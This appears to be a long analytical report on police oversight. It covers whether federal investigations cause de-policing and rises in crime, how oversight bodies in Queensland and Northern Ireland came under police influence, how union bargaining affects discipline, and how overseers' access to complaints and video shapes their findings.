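Both successful cases involved outside pressure. After years of refusing, New York's police department ordered officers to give written reasons just before a trial. The lawyers suing the city called the order "gamesmanship", but the chief of patrol testified that the timing was a coincidence. In Chicago, civilians handled some of the investigations. Neither case shows that internal oversight would improve conduct in a department without outside pressure.

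## Does outside scrutiny make police do less of their work?

Outside pressure helped improve officers' conduct in New York and Chicago, but it can also lead officers to do less police work. The largest cutbacks came when a government investigated a police department soon after a notorious killing, and homicides rose in those cities. Quieter scrutiny has led to smaller cutbacks or none, without a clear rise in crime. This comparison covers few cities, and researchers disagree about whether the investigations or the notorious killings caused the harm.

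### Why officers might pull back

The main objection to strong oversight is that it punishes officers for bad actions but almost never for inaction. An officer who searches the wrong person may face a complaint or a lawsuit. One who drives past a suspicious car faces little risk, even if the driver shoots someone an hour later, because nobody will connect the shooting with a stop that never happened. More scrutiny makes acting riskier but leaves inaction as safe as before. Officers may respond by doing less, which researchers call de-policing, and people in violent neighbourhoods could lose protection.

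But pulling back does not have to raise crime. *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?* (Campbell 2025) explains why with a model in which a police captain divides officers' effort between stops and other work, such as patrolling. If scrutiny brings heavier consequences for a bad stop, the captain shifts effort from stops to patrols. Crime rises only if the lost stops would have prevented more of it than the extra patrols do. When New York officers had to justify their stops in 2013, the ones they gave up were mostly fruitless, and Mummolo found no rise in homicides.

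The objection is hard to test because scandal and scrutiny usually arrive together. In April 2001 Cincinnati police shot and killed Timothy Thomas, a Black man. Riots followed, and a federal investigation began in May. *Policing the Police: The Impact of "Pattern-or-Practice" Investigations on Crime* (Devi and Fryer, 2020) cites research by Lan Shi, who found that arrests for minor offences then fell by 28 percent and serious crime rose by 16 percent. Shi could not separate the effect of the investigation from that of the riots because they happened within weeks of each other. Officers may have made fewer arrests because they feared the investigators or the crowds, and residents who had lost faith in the police may also have behaved differently.

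### Five investigations that followed notorious killings

Devi and Fryer tried to separate these effects by studying 27 pattern-or-practice investigations in 25 American cities. For each investigated city, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other cities chosen to match its earlier crime rate and demographics. They treated any gap that opened between the city and its control after the announcement as the effect of the investigation.

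Most of the investigations appear to have been harmless or beneficial. Crime fell on average after the 22 that began mainly because of complaints or lawsuits. Devi and Fryer estimate that each of these prevented about 61 homicides over two years.

The other five followed killings that drew national coverage, protests and riots. Besides Thomas, the victims were Tyisha Miller in Riverside, California, Michael Brown in Ferguson, Freddie Gray in Baltimore and Laquan McDonald in Chicago. Devi and Fryer combined Ferguson with neighbouring St. Louis. They estimate that the five investigations caused 893 additional homicides over two years, and more than 33,000 additional serious crimes. The estimated rise in homicides ranged from about 5 per 100,000 residents in Riverside to 54 in St. Louis. The rise in Riverside could be due to chance.

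Police in the five cities together fatally shot about 12 Black people a year. If the homicide estimates are right, it would have taken roughly 75 years to save as many lives as were lost in the extra homicides, even if the investigations had ended all such shootings. Devi and Fryer do not claim that the investigations did more harm than good overall, because their data leave out benefits such as fewer unlawful searches.

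Devi and Fryer's explanation is that officers abruptly pulled back. In Chicago, recorded contacts between police and civilians fell 89 percent, from 39,071 in the month before the announcement to 4,371 in the month after it. Some of this drop was due to paperwork, because on 1 January 2016 the department replaced a small index card with a two-page form as part of a lawsuit over unlawful stops. To exclude the form's effect, Devi and Fryer looked at the weeks between the announcement on 7 December and the form's introduction. Recorded contacts fell in those weeks too, from 1,132 on the day before the announcement to 838 a week after it and 359 three weeks after it.

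They attribute 80 percent of the monthly fall to the investigation. That may be an overestimate, because the last of those dates fell between Christmas and New Year. But the Chicago districts where contacts fell most also tended to have the largest increases in homicides, as we would expect if police pulling back had made the city more dangerous. This pattern also makes it less likely that officers were working as usual and just not recording contacts.

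### Was it the scandal or the investigation?

The timing in St. Louis is the best evidence that the investigation reduced police activity. On the day before Brown's death, officers recorded 674 activities they had started themselves, such as traffic stops and foot patrols. During the protests the daily figure fell as low as 64. It had recovered to 658 by the day before the Justice Department announced its investigation, then fell to 296 a month later and 183 a month after that. If the killing and the protests were the only cause, activity should not have fallen again after recovering.

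The pattern in Chicago was similar. Contacts dropped when the city released the video of McDonald's death, returned to normal within a week, and fell for much longer after the announcement. In Riverside, monthly stops fell from 2,996 to 1,181 within two months of the announcement and took 16 months to recover. This was in 1999, before social media or phones with cameras, so fear of appearing in a viral video cannot explain the drop.

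Evidence from Baltimore supports the opposite view. Police made 335 traffic stops on the day before they arrested Freddie Gray, and 8 on 28 April 2015, amid riots over his death. Devi and Fryer acknowledge that the investigation could hardly have lowered the number any further.

They also examined eight killings that appeared in widely viewed videos but did not lead to an investigation. Homicides in those cities rose by 2.9 per 100,000 residents over the following year, compared with 12.9 in the five investigated cities. Devi and Fryer conclude that scandals alone had no impact, but given their margin of error, a rise of 2.9 is unlikely to be due to chance. Scandals without investigations may therefore have increased homicides too, though by less.

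The scandals also differed in intensity. The five investigated cities averaged about 46 news articles on police misconduct in the month the investigation was announced, while the cities with a viral killing and no investigation averaged 11 in the month of the killing. In nearly every focus group that Devi and Fryer held, officers said they did not want to be in the next viral video. An investigation may have frightened officers partly by keeping their city in the news.

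The Council on Criminal Justice's *Governmental Oversight and Reform Measures* (2021) concludes that high-profile killings by police probably caused both the drop in police activity and the rise in crime, and that five cities are too few to show otherwise. It cites a study of 72 such killings, most of which did not lead to a consent decree. Afterwards, robberies and homicides rose by 10 to 17 percent, and arrests for minor offences fell by a third.

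The 72 killings show that a scandal can do harm without a consent decree. But homicides rose much less after them than the 48 percent that Devi and Fryer found in their five cities. The investigations may explain the difference, or those five scandals may have been worse. The terms of consent decrees are a less likely cause, because homicides in Chicago jumped when the investigation began in December 2015, and the city had no decree until 2019.

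Readers should also be cautious because Devi and Fryer first noticed that homicides had jumped in the five cities, and only then asked what those cities had in common. A notorious killing is a plausible answer, but a pattern found by searching through results needs testing on new cases. Devi and Fryer accept that their data cannot show whether later investigations would have the same effect.

### A quieter investigation in Seattle

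Seattle's investigation also followed a killing, but one that caused no riots and little public outrage. In August 2010 an officer shot and killed John T. Williams, a Native American woodcarver, about five seconds after stopping his patrol car. Civil liberties and community groups asked for a federal investigation, and the Justice Department announced one in March 2011. The police chief welcomed it as "a free audit".

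Campbell found that the stops officers chose to make fell by 24 percent during the investigation, and arrests from those stops fell by 28 percent. Traffic stops and stops for suspicious activity, where officers have wide discretion, made up 94 percent of the decline in stops. Checks on buildings and other premises did not fall. Officers cut back most in neighbourhoods where white residents were a minority. The complaint that led to the investigation had accused officers of using excessive force, particularly against people of colour.

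Serious crime did not detectably change. Campbell compared Seattle with a weighted mix of 82 police agencies that were not under federal investigation. He could rule out increases of more than 2.4 percent in car thefts, 2.5 percent in violent crime and 1.3 percent in property crime. Emergency calls and fatal car crashes also showed no clear sign of harm.

These limits are averages over nearly three years, but the investigation lasted about ten months and stops partly recovered afterwards, so the averages could hide a short rise in crime while officers were doing the least. Campbell also compared neighbourhoods within Seattle and could not rule out a 17 percent rise in car thefts. Homicides are so rare in the city that Campbell could not rule out an increase of as much as 37 percent.

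Even so, Seattle's officers seem to have been selective about what they gave up. Traffic stops became more likely to end in an arrest, which suggests that officers dropped some of the weaker ones. However, the arrest rate across all stops fell slightly. Patrol numbers stayed about the same.

Officers' reports on crimes that led to an arrest also grew by 42 words, or 26 percent. Campbell thinks officers were protecting themselves against criticism. Longer reports take time from other work, but they also make an arrest easier for a supervisor or a court to check. Campbell had no data on complaints, so the study cannot show whether officers treated people better.

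### Warnings that the public hardly noticed

Ba and Rivera (2019), in *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct*, addressed the problem of scandal more directly. They studied warning memos from the police union, which gave Chicago officers reason to be more careful but gave the public little reason to react. After the memos, serious complaints against officers fell significantly, while crime and officers' effort did not change.

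A later version appears in Rivera's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Economics of Policing and Crime* (2023), which traces the extra scrutiny to two unexpected court rulings that drew virtually no public reaction. The number of complaints usually depends on residents' willingness to complain as well as on police conduct. Residents who had not heard about the rulings were probably as willing to complain as before, so fewer complaints probably meant better conduct.

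After a major scandal in the same city, officers made fewer stops and used less force, and crime rose without a matching rise in arrests. Ba and Rivera argue that civilians changed their behaviour at the same time as the police, so reduced policing cannot explain all of the extra crime. The same argument applies to the five cities that Devi and Fryer studied.

*The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests* (Ba, Rim and Rivera, 2024) describes how officers learned of one such change. In March 2014 a court ruled that records of complaints against Chicago police were public. That August the police union's president discussed the ruling in a front-page letter in its newsletter. Complaints fell by 37 to 60 percent across these two events. Officers also made fewer arrests that ended without charges or in an acquittal.

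The officers with the most complaints improved their arrests least after the ruling, and they appear to have done less police work after the letter. Quiet scrutiny may therefore also make some officers do less, though perhaps those whose work residents would miss least.

In these cases, officers feared that their records would become public. Police unions usually object to something different, which is a powerful oversight body opening investigations. Jordan and Kim come closer to testing the effect of such investigations. In Chicago, complaints were assigned to supervising investigators more or less by chance, and some supervisors were more likely than others to obtain the sworn statements that opened a full investigation.

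These more thorough supervisors reduced new complaints, but their effect on arrests changed after a scandal. Officers who happened to be assigned one made more arrests than other officers before the scandal and fewer after it. Because both groups worked in the same city at the same time and were all affected by the scandal, thorough investigation itself seems to have had a different effect once the police were already under intense pressure. This evidence comes from a single scandal, though, and more arrests do not always mean better policing.

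### Routine scrutiny and scrutiny in a crisis

Police seem to pull back less under routine scrutiny than under scrutiny that begins in a crisis. The investigations of individual officers described earlier also fit this pattern, since neither Mikdash nor Rozema and Schanzenbach found clear signs of pulling back. Officers who expect regular checks can learn what the checkers want, while those who hear about an investigation during protests outside their station may reasonably decide that doing nothing is safest.

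Few cases support this contrast. Devi and Fryer had police activity data for only one of their 22 calmer investigations, in Albuquerque, where traffic stops did not change. Seattle adds a second city. Pittsburgh, where a federal investigation began in 1996, is a counterexample. In a survey there, 79 percent of officers said the consent decree had made police less proactive, and Devi and Fryer estimate that crime rose. The crisis cases come from five cities. One is Chicago, which is also the setting for the research by Ba and Rivera and by Jordan and Kim, so several of the findings may reflect the peculiarities of one police department.

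Campbell suggests that the Justice Department should audit police departments before a high-profile incident forces it to investigate. The Council on Criminal Justice similarly wants it to choose departments based on data instead of headlines. Both ideas fit the evidence, but neither addresses what a government should do once someone has died and the public is demanding answers. Regulators face the same problem after an AI incident. To find out what works in that situation, researchers would need to compare equally serious scandals with and without an investigation. Devi and Fryer's analysis of eight viral killings is only a rough attempt at this.

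Devi and Fryer propose increasing the penalties for unconstitutional policing and reducing the chance that an officer faces a wrongful accusation after a controversial encounter. An honest officer would then have no more reason than before to avoid a justified stop. Nobody has tested this combination, and it would work only if officers trusted investigators to clear them when they had done nothing wrong.

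## How do oversight bodies come under the influence of the police?

Oversight bodies seem to come under police influence mostly by relying on the police for staff and cooperation, rather than through bribes or threats. The best-documented cases are in Queensland, Australia, and in Northern Ireland. Both oversight bodies had strong formal powers, but outside reviewers found the Queensland body weak and the Northern Ireland body less independent than it should have been. The reviewers did not prove that the police controlled either body. Police unions can also weaken discipline by bargaining over its rules, and a Florida study links bargaining rights to more violent misconduct.

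### How capture can happen

Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Oversight bodies need people who can run serious investigations, and many of those people learned how in the police. Some are still police officers, on secondment to the oversight body, and will return to the police when the posting ends. Even civilian investigators may start to see cases as the police do if they deal with the same officers every week.

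Shared projects create a different pressure, because an overseer that runs operations with the police needs their goodwill. Appointments can also give the police influence. New York's police commissioner, who has the final say on discipline, picks some of the civilian board's members. Politicians can weaken an overseer by underfunding it or leaving its top job empty. An auditor of AI systems may feel similar pressure if the developer pays for the audit.

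The police can also influence the rules. If the rules make misconduct hard to prove, a completely impartial investigator will still clear most officers.

Capture is hard to prove because an overseer may also reach a lenient decision when it is short of staff or when the officer did nothing wrong. A researcher would need evidence that police influence changed the decision.

### Queensland's Criminal Justice Commission

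In *Civilian oversight of police*, Prenzler (2000) looked for evidence of police influence in reports on major issues involving the Queensland police and the state's Criminal Justice Commission. The commission oversaw the police, but it also worked with them against organised crime and helped police managers. It relied on seconded police officers to carry out investigations.

Prenzler found no confirmed case of direct capture. The commission had sometimes enforced the rules zealously, but it was generally weak at enforcing them and at giving the police direction. He thought that its reliance on seconded officers, its joint operations and its role in helping police managers had exposed it to capture. An agency that needs detectives for an operation has a reason to avoid conflict with the force that supplies them, and an agency that has helped to design a police policy will find it awkward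 to criticise that policy later.

The strongest evidence of harm came from audits of investigations, which indicated that police involvement in investigations and discipline had contributed to many complaints falling away during the process. But Prenzler also suggested that the commission might have been trying to appease the police, had an overly legalistic culture and did not check the quality of its work well enough. Appeasement is close to capture, but the other two problems could weaken an overseer without any police influence.

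He recommended separating the commission more clearly from the police, assessing the quality of its work, and ending its role in helping police managers so that it could concentrate on police conduct. In *Queensland's New Crime and Corruption Commission*, Prenzler (2022) went further, arguing that a model commission would investigate every complaint itself, using trained civilian investigators. As a compromise, it could investigate only the intermediate and serious ones.

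Queensland did not follow this advice for long, if at all. *Reconciling stakeholder interests in police complaints and discipline systems* (Prenzler, Mihinjac and Porter, 2013) classed the state's system as police-dominated. The police handled most complaints, and police officers seconded to the oversight agency carried out its own investigations.

In 2022 an inquiry headed by the former judge Tony Fitzgerald told the latest successor body, the Crime and Corruption Commission, to recruit more skilled civilians and rely less on seconded police, according to InDaily Queensland's *Brought to heel* (2022). The inquiry followed a bungled investigation into a city council, so it is not evidence that the commission had been lenient with the police. But the Queensland Police Service defended the use of seconded officers and told the inquiry that it was "a key partner agency" to the commission, although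 Prenzler thought the police should not be partners of the body that oversees them.

An oversight body can use seconded police officers but limit what they do. Tasmania's Integrity Commission occasionally borrows police officers to gather facts but keeps them out of decisions on charges, according to *A summary of key submissions prepared by Commission staff*, which the Queensland inquiry published.

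Prenzler told the Parliament of Victoria that most Australian oversight agencies largely receive complaints and refer them back to the police. Walsh's *Police Complaints Procedures in the United Kingdom and Ireland* lists capture and continued reliance on police investigators among the reasons reforms there have disappointed.

### Northern Ireland's police ombudsman

The Police Ombudsman for Northern Ireland should have been much harder to capture. Politicians created the office after the 1998 peace agreement to investigate complaints against the police independently. Its investigators have the powers of a police constable, and the ombudsman can open a case without a complaint. Serving officers from the local force cannot investigate. In 2013, Prenzler and colleagues knew of no other system as independent.

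The office's chief executive, Sam Pollock, resigned on 31 March 2011. He alleged a "significant lowering of the professional independence" between the office and the police, and accused government officials of meddling. The ombudsman, Al Hutchinson, insisted that his office was independent and asked the criminal justice inspectorate to investigate. A separate review cleared the Northern Ireland Office, a UK government department, of interfering but concluded that Hutchinson's poor leadership had made his office less effective, according to The Detail's *Ombudsman loses staff trust over withheld intelligence*.

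*An inspection into the independence of the Office of the Police Ombudsman* (Criminal Justice Inspection Northern Ireland, 2011) found few problems with how the office handled complaints about recent conduct, which made up most of its work at around 3,500 a year. The problems were mainly in 121 historical cases. Most of these concerned how the police had handled incidents during the Troubles, the decades of violence before the peace agreement, and some involved allegations that officers had colluded in murder.

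One rewritten report concerned the bombing of McGurk's Bar, which killed 15 people. Early drafts criticised the police. A senior director then ordered a different investigator to review the work, and the version that families received in July 2010 was milder. The office withdrew it because of mistakes and issued a more critical version in February 2011, which the chief constable rejected. The investigator who reviewed the early work thought the evidence was too weak for some of the harsher findings, so the softening may have been in good faith.

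The inspectors described another rewritten report without naming the case. The Detail, which obtained a leaked draft of the inspectors' report, identified the case as a 1988 bombing in Derry that killed three people. The victims' families alleged that the police had known about the bomb and let civilians die to protect an informer. The ombudsman's investigators considered their work complete in October 2008 and told the families what they had found. In early May 2010 senior staff seemed to accept the investigators' report. After a meeting later that month, one director dictated a new version to another. Its findings were substantially different and less critical of the police. The inspectors could find no reason for the change except a different reading of the intelligence. The new version was still a draft that the office could have changed again.

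A five-person Confidential Unit controlled investigators' access to secret material. When investigators applied to the unit, its members obtained or viewed the police files and wrote a summary. Investigators needed permission from the senior director of investigations to see the originals. The inspectors described the handling of intelligence as "former police talking to the police".

Some investigators believed that they were not getting all the intelligence, although members of the unit believed that they saw all of it. The inspectors did not establish that anyone had withheld intelligence, so The Detail's headline was stronger than the evidence supported. But the distrust was itself harmful, because senior staff could not properly check a report if they doubted the material behind it.

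The unit worked under procedures that came partly from a 2008 review by four senior English police officers. Strict controls were reasonable because a leak could get someone killed. However, nobody on the review team represented civilian oversight, and the inspectors found that the team had not seriously considered what an overseer would need.

### Who had the influence?

Employing former police officers does not by itself explain the problem. About half of the investigators on current cases had some police background, and the inspectors had few concerns about that work. On the historical team, fewer than 40 percent did, and none had served in the Northern Ireland police or the military.

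Police experience may have mattered more among the office's leaders. A three-person executive board made the main decisions, and Pollock was the only member who had not been a police officer. One staff member believed the office had agreed not to mention Special Branch, the police intelligence branch, in its reports. This was apparently a misunderstanding, but the inspectors thought it showed a tendency towards the police perspective.

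Seconded officers caused problems here too, even when they came from outside the local force. An officer from England investigated a minor complaint made in 2003 and found it unsubstantiated. The local police then investigated the people who had complained, and the case reached the Crown Court, where the judge directed not guilty verdicts. The officer had done work that the police should have done, if anyone should have. The inspectors blamed poor supervision and found no evidence that he had meant to undermine the office's independence.

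The office was also short of money. Its historical team had 13 investigators, and Hutchinson said the team could deal with only two cases a year, so clearing the backlog would take about 50 years. For one joint investigation, the police assigned around 40 officers, while the office could spare one acting senior investigator with some support. Yet the office had failed to finish its application for more funding, which looks more like bad management than capture by the police.

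The inspectors concluded that the office's handling of historical cases had lowered its operational independence, but not that the police controlled it. Public confidence is a poor way to detect capture, because in this case the public had hardly noticed a problem. Among people who had heard of the office, 80 percent still thought it was independent of the police, down from 86 percent in 2008.

### Repairing the office

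Hutchinson accepted the inspectors' recommendation to suspend historical investigations, except those run jointly with the police. He left in January 2012. Michael Maguire, who had headed the inspectorate when it criticised the office, succeeded him that July.

Maguire took part in every stage of historical investigations instead of waiting for a finished report. The office recruited experienced senior investigators and set up a separate team to review their work. It also took legal advice on when a former police officer should stay off a case, and gave staff clear guidance. Staff had previously decided for themselves whether they had a conflict of interest.

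The inspectorate's follow-up review, *The independence of the Office of the Police Ombudsman for Northern Ireland* (2013), found that the office had fully met four of the six recommendations but only partly met the two on the Confidential Unit and the final approval of reports. The inspectors recommended restarting the historical cases, but said they could not judge whether the office was fully independent again until it had published some reports. They were also assessing their own former boss, although two of the four inspectors came from a different inspectorate.

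The reform did not depend on removing former police officers. In 2011 the inspectors argued that the office could not investigate serious crime without the skills gained from police experience. This conflicts with Prenzler's preference for civilian investigators, though his plan includes training them. The changes in Belfast should have made it harder for a director to rewrite a finding without a good reason. But the leader, the staff and the procedures all changed at about the same time, so nobody can say which mattered most.

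### Six months without an ombudsman

The office had a different weakness in 2025 and 2026, when it lacked senior leadership. Marie Anderson, then the ombudsman, was on extended sick leave while the office also had no permanent chief executive, according to Irish Legal News' *Northern Ireland police ombudsman missing two most senior staff members*. She resigned in December 2025. The office's legal powers belong to the ombudsman personally, and the Police Ombudsman for Northern Ireland's *Five year legislative review* explains that the law does not let anyone fill the post temporarily.

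Northern Ireland's first and deputy first ministers, who appoint the ombudsman, did not announce a replacement until 24 June 2026. They chose Jacqui Durkin, who, like Maguire, had led the criminal justice inspectorate. The government had given the office until 30 April 2026 to report on historical cases, according to 4ni's *Six month extension for legacy investigations*, and the post was vacant on that date. The office had also finished but not released a report on the police investigation into the 2001 murder of the journalist Martin O'Hagan. In *Northern Ireland* (2026), Amnesty International urged Durkin to make publishing it her first task.

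The delay shows that politicians can stall a legally powerful overseer by failing to act, though nothing suggests that the police caused it. The office has proposed a law that would allow an interim ombudsman.

Funding also remains a problem. The UK Parliament is considering a bill on the Troubles that would give the office new duties, and Durkin says there is no agreement on how to pay for them. 4ni's *Police Ombudsman Backs Call For Troubles Bill Reforms* (2026) reports that she wants a single separate body to investigate all Troubles cases so that her office can concentrate on present-day policing.

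### How unions influence the rules

In the United States, police unions influence discipline through contracts and state laws. Florida law, for example, lets accused officers see the witness statements, video and other evidence before investigators interview them. This keeps honest officers from being surprised by evidence in the interview, but it also helps anyone who plans to lie prepare a story that fits the evidence.

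Bargaining could also reduce misconduct by raising pay. *Collective Bargaining Rights and Police Misconduct* (Dharmapala, McAdams and Rappaport, 2018) tested which effect was larger. In January 2003, the Florida Supreme Court gave county sheriffs' deputies the right to bargain collectively. City police officers in Florida already had that right and do similar work, so they could serve as a comparison group.

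Dharmapala and colleagues used 1996 to 2015 data from a state database of serious misconduct, most of which the officer's own agency had already found proven. They counted incidents involving actual or threatened violence. After the ruling, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.62 incidents a year per sheriff's office and fell from 0.24 to about 0.20 per city department. After adjusting for differences such as the number of officers and arrests, they estimated that bargaining rights had increased violent incidents by about 40 percent. For a typical sheriff's office with 210 deputies, that is one extra incident every five years.

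The two kinds of agency had followed similar trends before 2003, which makes the comparison more convincing. Violent incidents also seemed to rise in offices that never signed a union contract, though the evidence there was weaker. This suggests that the increase was not just a result of unions making sheriffs record misconduct more formally. In the journal version, Dharmapala, McAdams and Rappaport (2022) report that the result holds for officers hired before the ruling, which suggests that existing deputies feared punishment less, not that sheriffs had begun to hire more violent people.

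The study did not test particular contract terms, so it cannot show which protections caused the harm. Another researcher, Goncalves, compared Florida agencies whose officers had voted for a union with those whose officers had voted against one, and found no significant effect on misconduct. His estimates ruled out an increase of more than about 10 to 20 percent. The two studies may be compatible, because most of his agencies were city departments that had bargaining rights whichever way the vote went, and he counted other misconduct as well as violence. Still, the first study's result comes from one court ruling in one state, and unions may not have the same effect elsewhere.

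A government can limit an overseer's powers even without a union contract. In 2007 Northern Ireland's first police ombudsman made 26 recommendations, including one for a power to compel retired officers to give evidence. Only four were kept, and senior staff gave inspectors different accounts of how the others came to be dropped.

### The charge of bias against the police

Police unions often make the opposite complaint, that civilian overseers are biased against officers. This worry is reasonable, because the public wants someone punished after a scandal that leads a city to create a board, and an investigator who assumes complainants are truthful will treat some officers unfairly.

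Jon Burrows, who leads the Ulster Unionist Party and used to run the Northern Ireland police's discipline branch, raised this concern in August 2026 in response to an interview in which Durkin discussed officers who abuse their position for sexual purposes. According to 4ni's *Burrows Presses Police Ombudsman For Impartiality Assurances* (2026), he argued that presuming an allegation to be true leads logically to presuming the officer guilty, and that investigators who fail to test the evidence let down genuine victims.

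The ombudsman's results do not suggest an office determined to convict. Members of the public made 350 allegations of assault by officers in 2025–26. 4ni's *Police Ombudsman Sets Out PSNI Use Of Force Findings To Policing Board* (2026) reports that the office had investigated 148 of them by September and identified concerns in three. These figures are about force, though, and Burrows was mainly concerned with sexual misconduct.

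Surveys of officers who have been through the process are also evidence against the charge. Prenzler and colleagues collected six years of survey results from Northern Ireland, ending in 2011–12. On average, 71 percent of officers were satisfied overall and 84 percent thought the office had treated them fairly. An average of 59 percent of complainants were satisfied overall, although only 41 percent liked the outcome. In 24 of 26 surveys from police-dominated systems elsewhere, most complainants were unhappy with every aspect the survey covered.

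We would expect officers to be satisfied with a fair overseer, but also with a captured one. Complainants' views help to distinguish the two, since most complainants would probably be dissatisfied with an office that simply protected the police. But some of these surveys date from the years when the office was rewriting its historical reports. The surveys mainly reflect ordinary complaints, and they cannot show whether the findings were correct.

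A better test would be to give a sample of closed files to reviewers who do not know what the overseer decided, and compare their conclusions with the overseer's. Finding that the overseer was consistently harsher than the reviewers would support the unions' complaint, while finding that it was consistently more lenient would be a reason to look for capture.

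## What happens when overseers depend on the police for evidence?

Overseers who depend on the police for evidence may get it late or not at all, even when they have a legal right to it. Video helps them decide complaints that would otherwise come down to one person's word against another's, but the police usually hold the footage. Overseers also depend on the public, because most investigations begin with a complaint. Research in Chicago shows that an inconvenient process stops people from completing their complaints.

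### Who controls the evidence

Investigators mainly rely on complaints, testimony, records and video. Residents choose whether to complain, through a process that lawmakers and oversight agencies can make easier or harder. Complainants and witnesses can refuse to talk, but a police department can order its officers to answer questions. The department also keeps its own records and body-camera footage. Shops and bystanders may have other video, but investigators have to find it before someone deletes it.

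A legal right to evidence does not guarantee that an overseer will get all of it in time to use it. The Civilian Complaint Review Board's *Annual Report 2025* reprints the part of the New York City Charter on the board's powers. The police department must "cooperate fully" and supply the records the board needs, unless the law forbids disclosure, and the board can go to court to enforce its subpoenas. But this part of the Charter sets no deadline for handing over records, and interviews must follow the department's own procedures for questioning officers.

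Many overseers have weaker rights to evidence. In *Management of Police Misconduct Investigations*, Ba, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) found civilian oversight bodies at 69 of the 100 largest American police agencies, but only 42 of the 69 could issue subpoenas.

Direct access to evidence may help overseers more than the power to subpoena it. Civilian investigators in Chicago can open body-camera footage directly on the system that stores it, according to *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct* (Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues, 2021). New York's investigators have to ask the police for footage. Even in Northern Ireland, some of the ombudsman's investigators suspected that they were not seeing all the intelligence. An outside auditor of an AI model could have the same doubts if the developer decided what the auditor saw.

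### The cost of completing a complaint

In Chicago it was easy to start a complaint but much harder to complete one. People could begin by phone, by post or online, but from the end of 2010 they also had to visit the oversight agency's only office to sign an affidavit swearing that the allegation was true. The officer did not have to answer questions until the complainant had signed. If the complainant never signed, the agency ended the investigation and classified the complaint as "not sustained", and it did not stay on the officer's disciplinary history.

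*Going the Extra Mile* (Ba, 2020) used the agency's office move in December 2011 to measure how much the journey affected whether people signed. The old office was on the South Side, near two subway lines. The new one was about five miles away on the Near West Side, served only by bus. The trip became longer for people on the South Side and shorter for those near the new office, for reasons unrelated to how the police had treated them. Ba compared how often people signed before and after the move in areas where the journey had changed by different amounts.

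People were less likely to sign when they had farther to go. Ba found that one standard deviation of extra distance (roughly the typical gap between an area's distance and the average) reduced the likelihood of a signature by 6.2 percent for complaints about force, searches or verbal abuse. The reduction was 16.3 percent for complaints that the police had failed to help someone. Someone whom the police have hurt or searched probably has a stronger reason to make the trip than someone whose call for help they ignored.

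Ba also found that in areas where most residents were not white, officers used force more often the farther the area was from the office. Officers may behave worse where complaints are less likely to reach an investigator. This evidence is less convincing than the result on signatures, because Ba reports that most officers did not know about the move, at least at first. It is unclear how the move would have changed their conduct, unless officers who faced fewer investigations gradually became less careful.

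A long journey may also discourage weak complaints. In Black neighbourhoods, investigators sustained a higher share of complaints about incidents far from the office, as we would expect if people made a long trip only when they had a strong case. Using a statistical model, Ba estimated that if Chicago dropped the affidavit, investigations of failures to help would increase by about 38 percent and investigations of more serious allegations by about 5 percent. But the sustained rate for the serious allegations would fall by nearly 10 percent. This is another reason not to judge a police department by its sustained rate.

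Ba estimated that Black complainants would give up about twice as much time as others to complete a complaint. But investigators sustained 2.7 percent of their allegations that officers had violated their rights, compared with 11.1 percent for Hispanic complainants and 30.4 percent for white complainants. These figures alone don't establish whether investigators were biased or had different evidence.

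### Unproven complaints as a warning

The main argument for requiring an affidavit is that it protects officers from false accusations. If the requirement works, sworn complaints should predict misconduct better than unsworn ones. Rozema and Schanzenbach tested this in their 2019 study of Chicago, which used 50,000 civilian allegations from 2002 to 2014. Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research summarized the research in *Predicting Police Misconduct* (2018), which reports that allegations without an affidavit predicted serious misconduct just as well as those with one. Chicago had dismissed just over half of all civilian allegations because they lacked an affidavit, so it was ignoring a lot of useful information.

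The 1 percent of officers with the most allegations generated almost five times as many payouts in civil rights lawsuits as the average officer, and four times the total damages. The number of allegations against officers did not change when they switched districts. This partly answers the objection that officers in dangerous districts attract more complaints however well they behave. The answer is only partial because an officer who makes many stops in one district may make just as many in the next.

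Removing these officers would not have solved Chicago's problem. If 1 percent of officers generate four times the average damages, they account for only about 4 percent of the total. Rozema and Schanzenbach estimated that replacing them would have saved the city more than $6 million between 2009 and 2014. Chicago paid nearly $50 million a year over that period, so the saving would have been about 2 percent.

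Complaints are also poor predictors of rare events. Jason Van Dyke, the officer who killed Laquan McDonald, was among the worst 3 percent of officers for complaints, with more than 20 allegations since 2000. In a department of about 12,000, that group includes about 360 officers, and very few of them will ever kill someone unlawfully. A long complaint history is a good reason to supervise an officer more closely, but it does not prove the latest allegation.

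New York's Charter bars the board from basing a finding on earlier complaints that it did not substantiate, or solely on an unsworn statement. This doesn't stop a police manager from treating repeated complaints as a warning.

### Labels that hide serious allegations

An overseer who receives many complaints can still misunderstand them if the police describe them badly. Ba, Kaplan and colleagues studied complaints in New York, Chicago and Philadelphia. In Philadelphia they also read over 9,000 confidential accounts of investigations, which let them compare the public label on a complaint with what the complainant had alleged.

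In Philadelphia's public data, 36 percent of the complaints labelled "departmental violations" were serious, including allegations of unlawful searches and arrests, theft and mishandled evidence. The label might lead readers to expect lateness or missing paperwork instead.

Vague labels are a particular problem for auditors and monitors looking for patterns. Suppose complaints about illegal searches double in one district, but investigators file many of them as departmental violations. An auditor who relies on the categories could miss the increase. Reading the files would reveal it, but the auditor would need permission and enough staff to get through thousands of pages.

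Ba and colleagues argue that poor investigations also reduce the evidence available later, because people stop complaining when they think it is pointless. They tested part of this with surveys in the same three cities. Statistics on how rarely complaints led to a finding or a punishment lowered people's trust in the police. Detailed accounts of how investigators handled cases left a better impression. The 2023 draft has no results yet on whether people became less willing to complain, which is the most important step in the argument.

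### How video affects findings

New York's latest figures are almost no help in judging how much video matters, because nearly all the full investigations had it. The Civilian Complaint Review Board's *Executive Director's Monthly Report* (2026) for June gives a substantiation rate of 40 percent in full investigations with video and zero in those without it. The board completed 127 full investigations that month and substantiated 51 of them, so the rate with video rounds to 40 percent only if at most one investigation lacked video. The Civilian Complaint Review Board (2026) reported a similar contrast for January, 51 percent against zero, but it is no more useful because the rate for all cases was also 51 percent.

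These rates cover video of any kind, including footage from security cameras and phones. The board obtained body-camera footage in 93 percent of its full investigations in 2025, so few cases without video now remain for comparison.

An older comparison is more informative. DNAinfo (2015) reported that the board had substantiated more than 50 percent of cases with video and 22 percent of those without. This was before most New York officers wore cameras, so many cases had no video. But the cases with video may have been stronger to begin with, for example because a bystander is more likely to start filming when an officer is obviously out of control.

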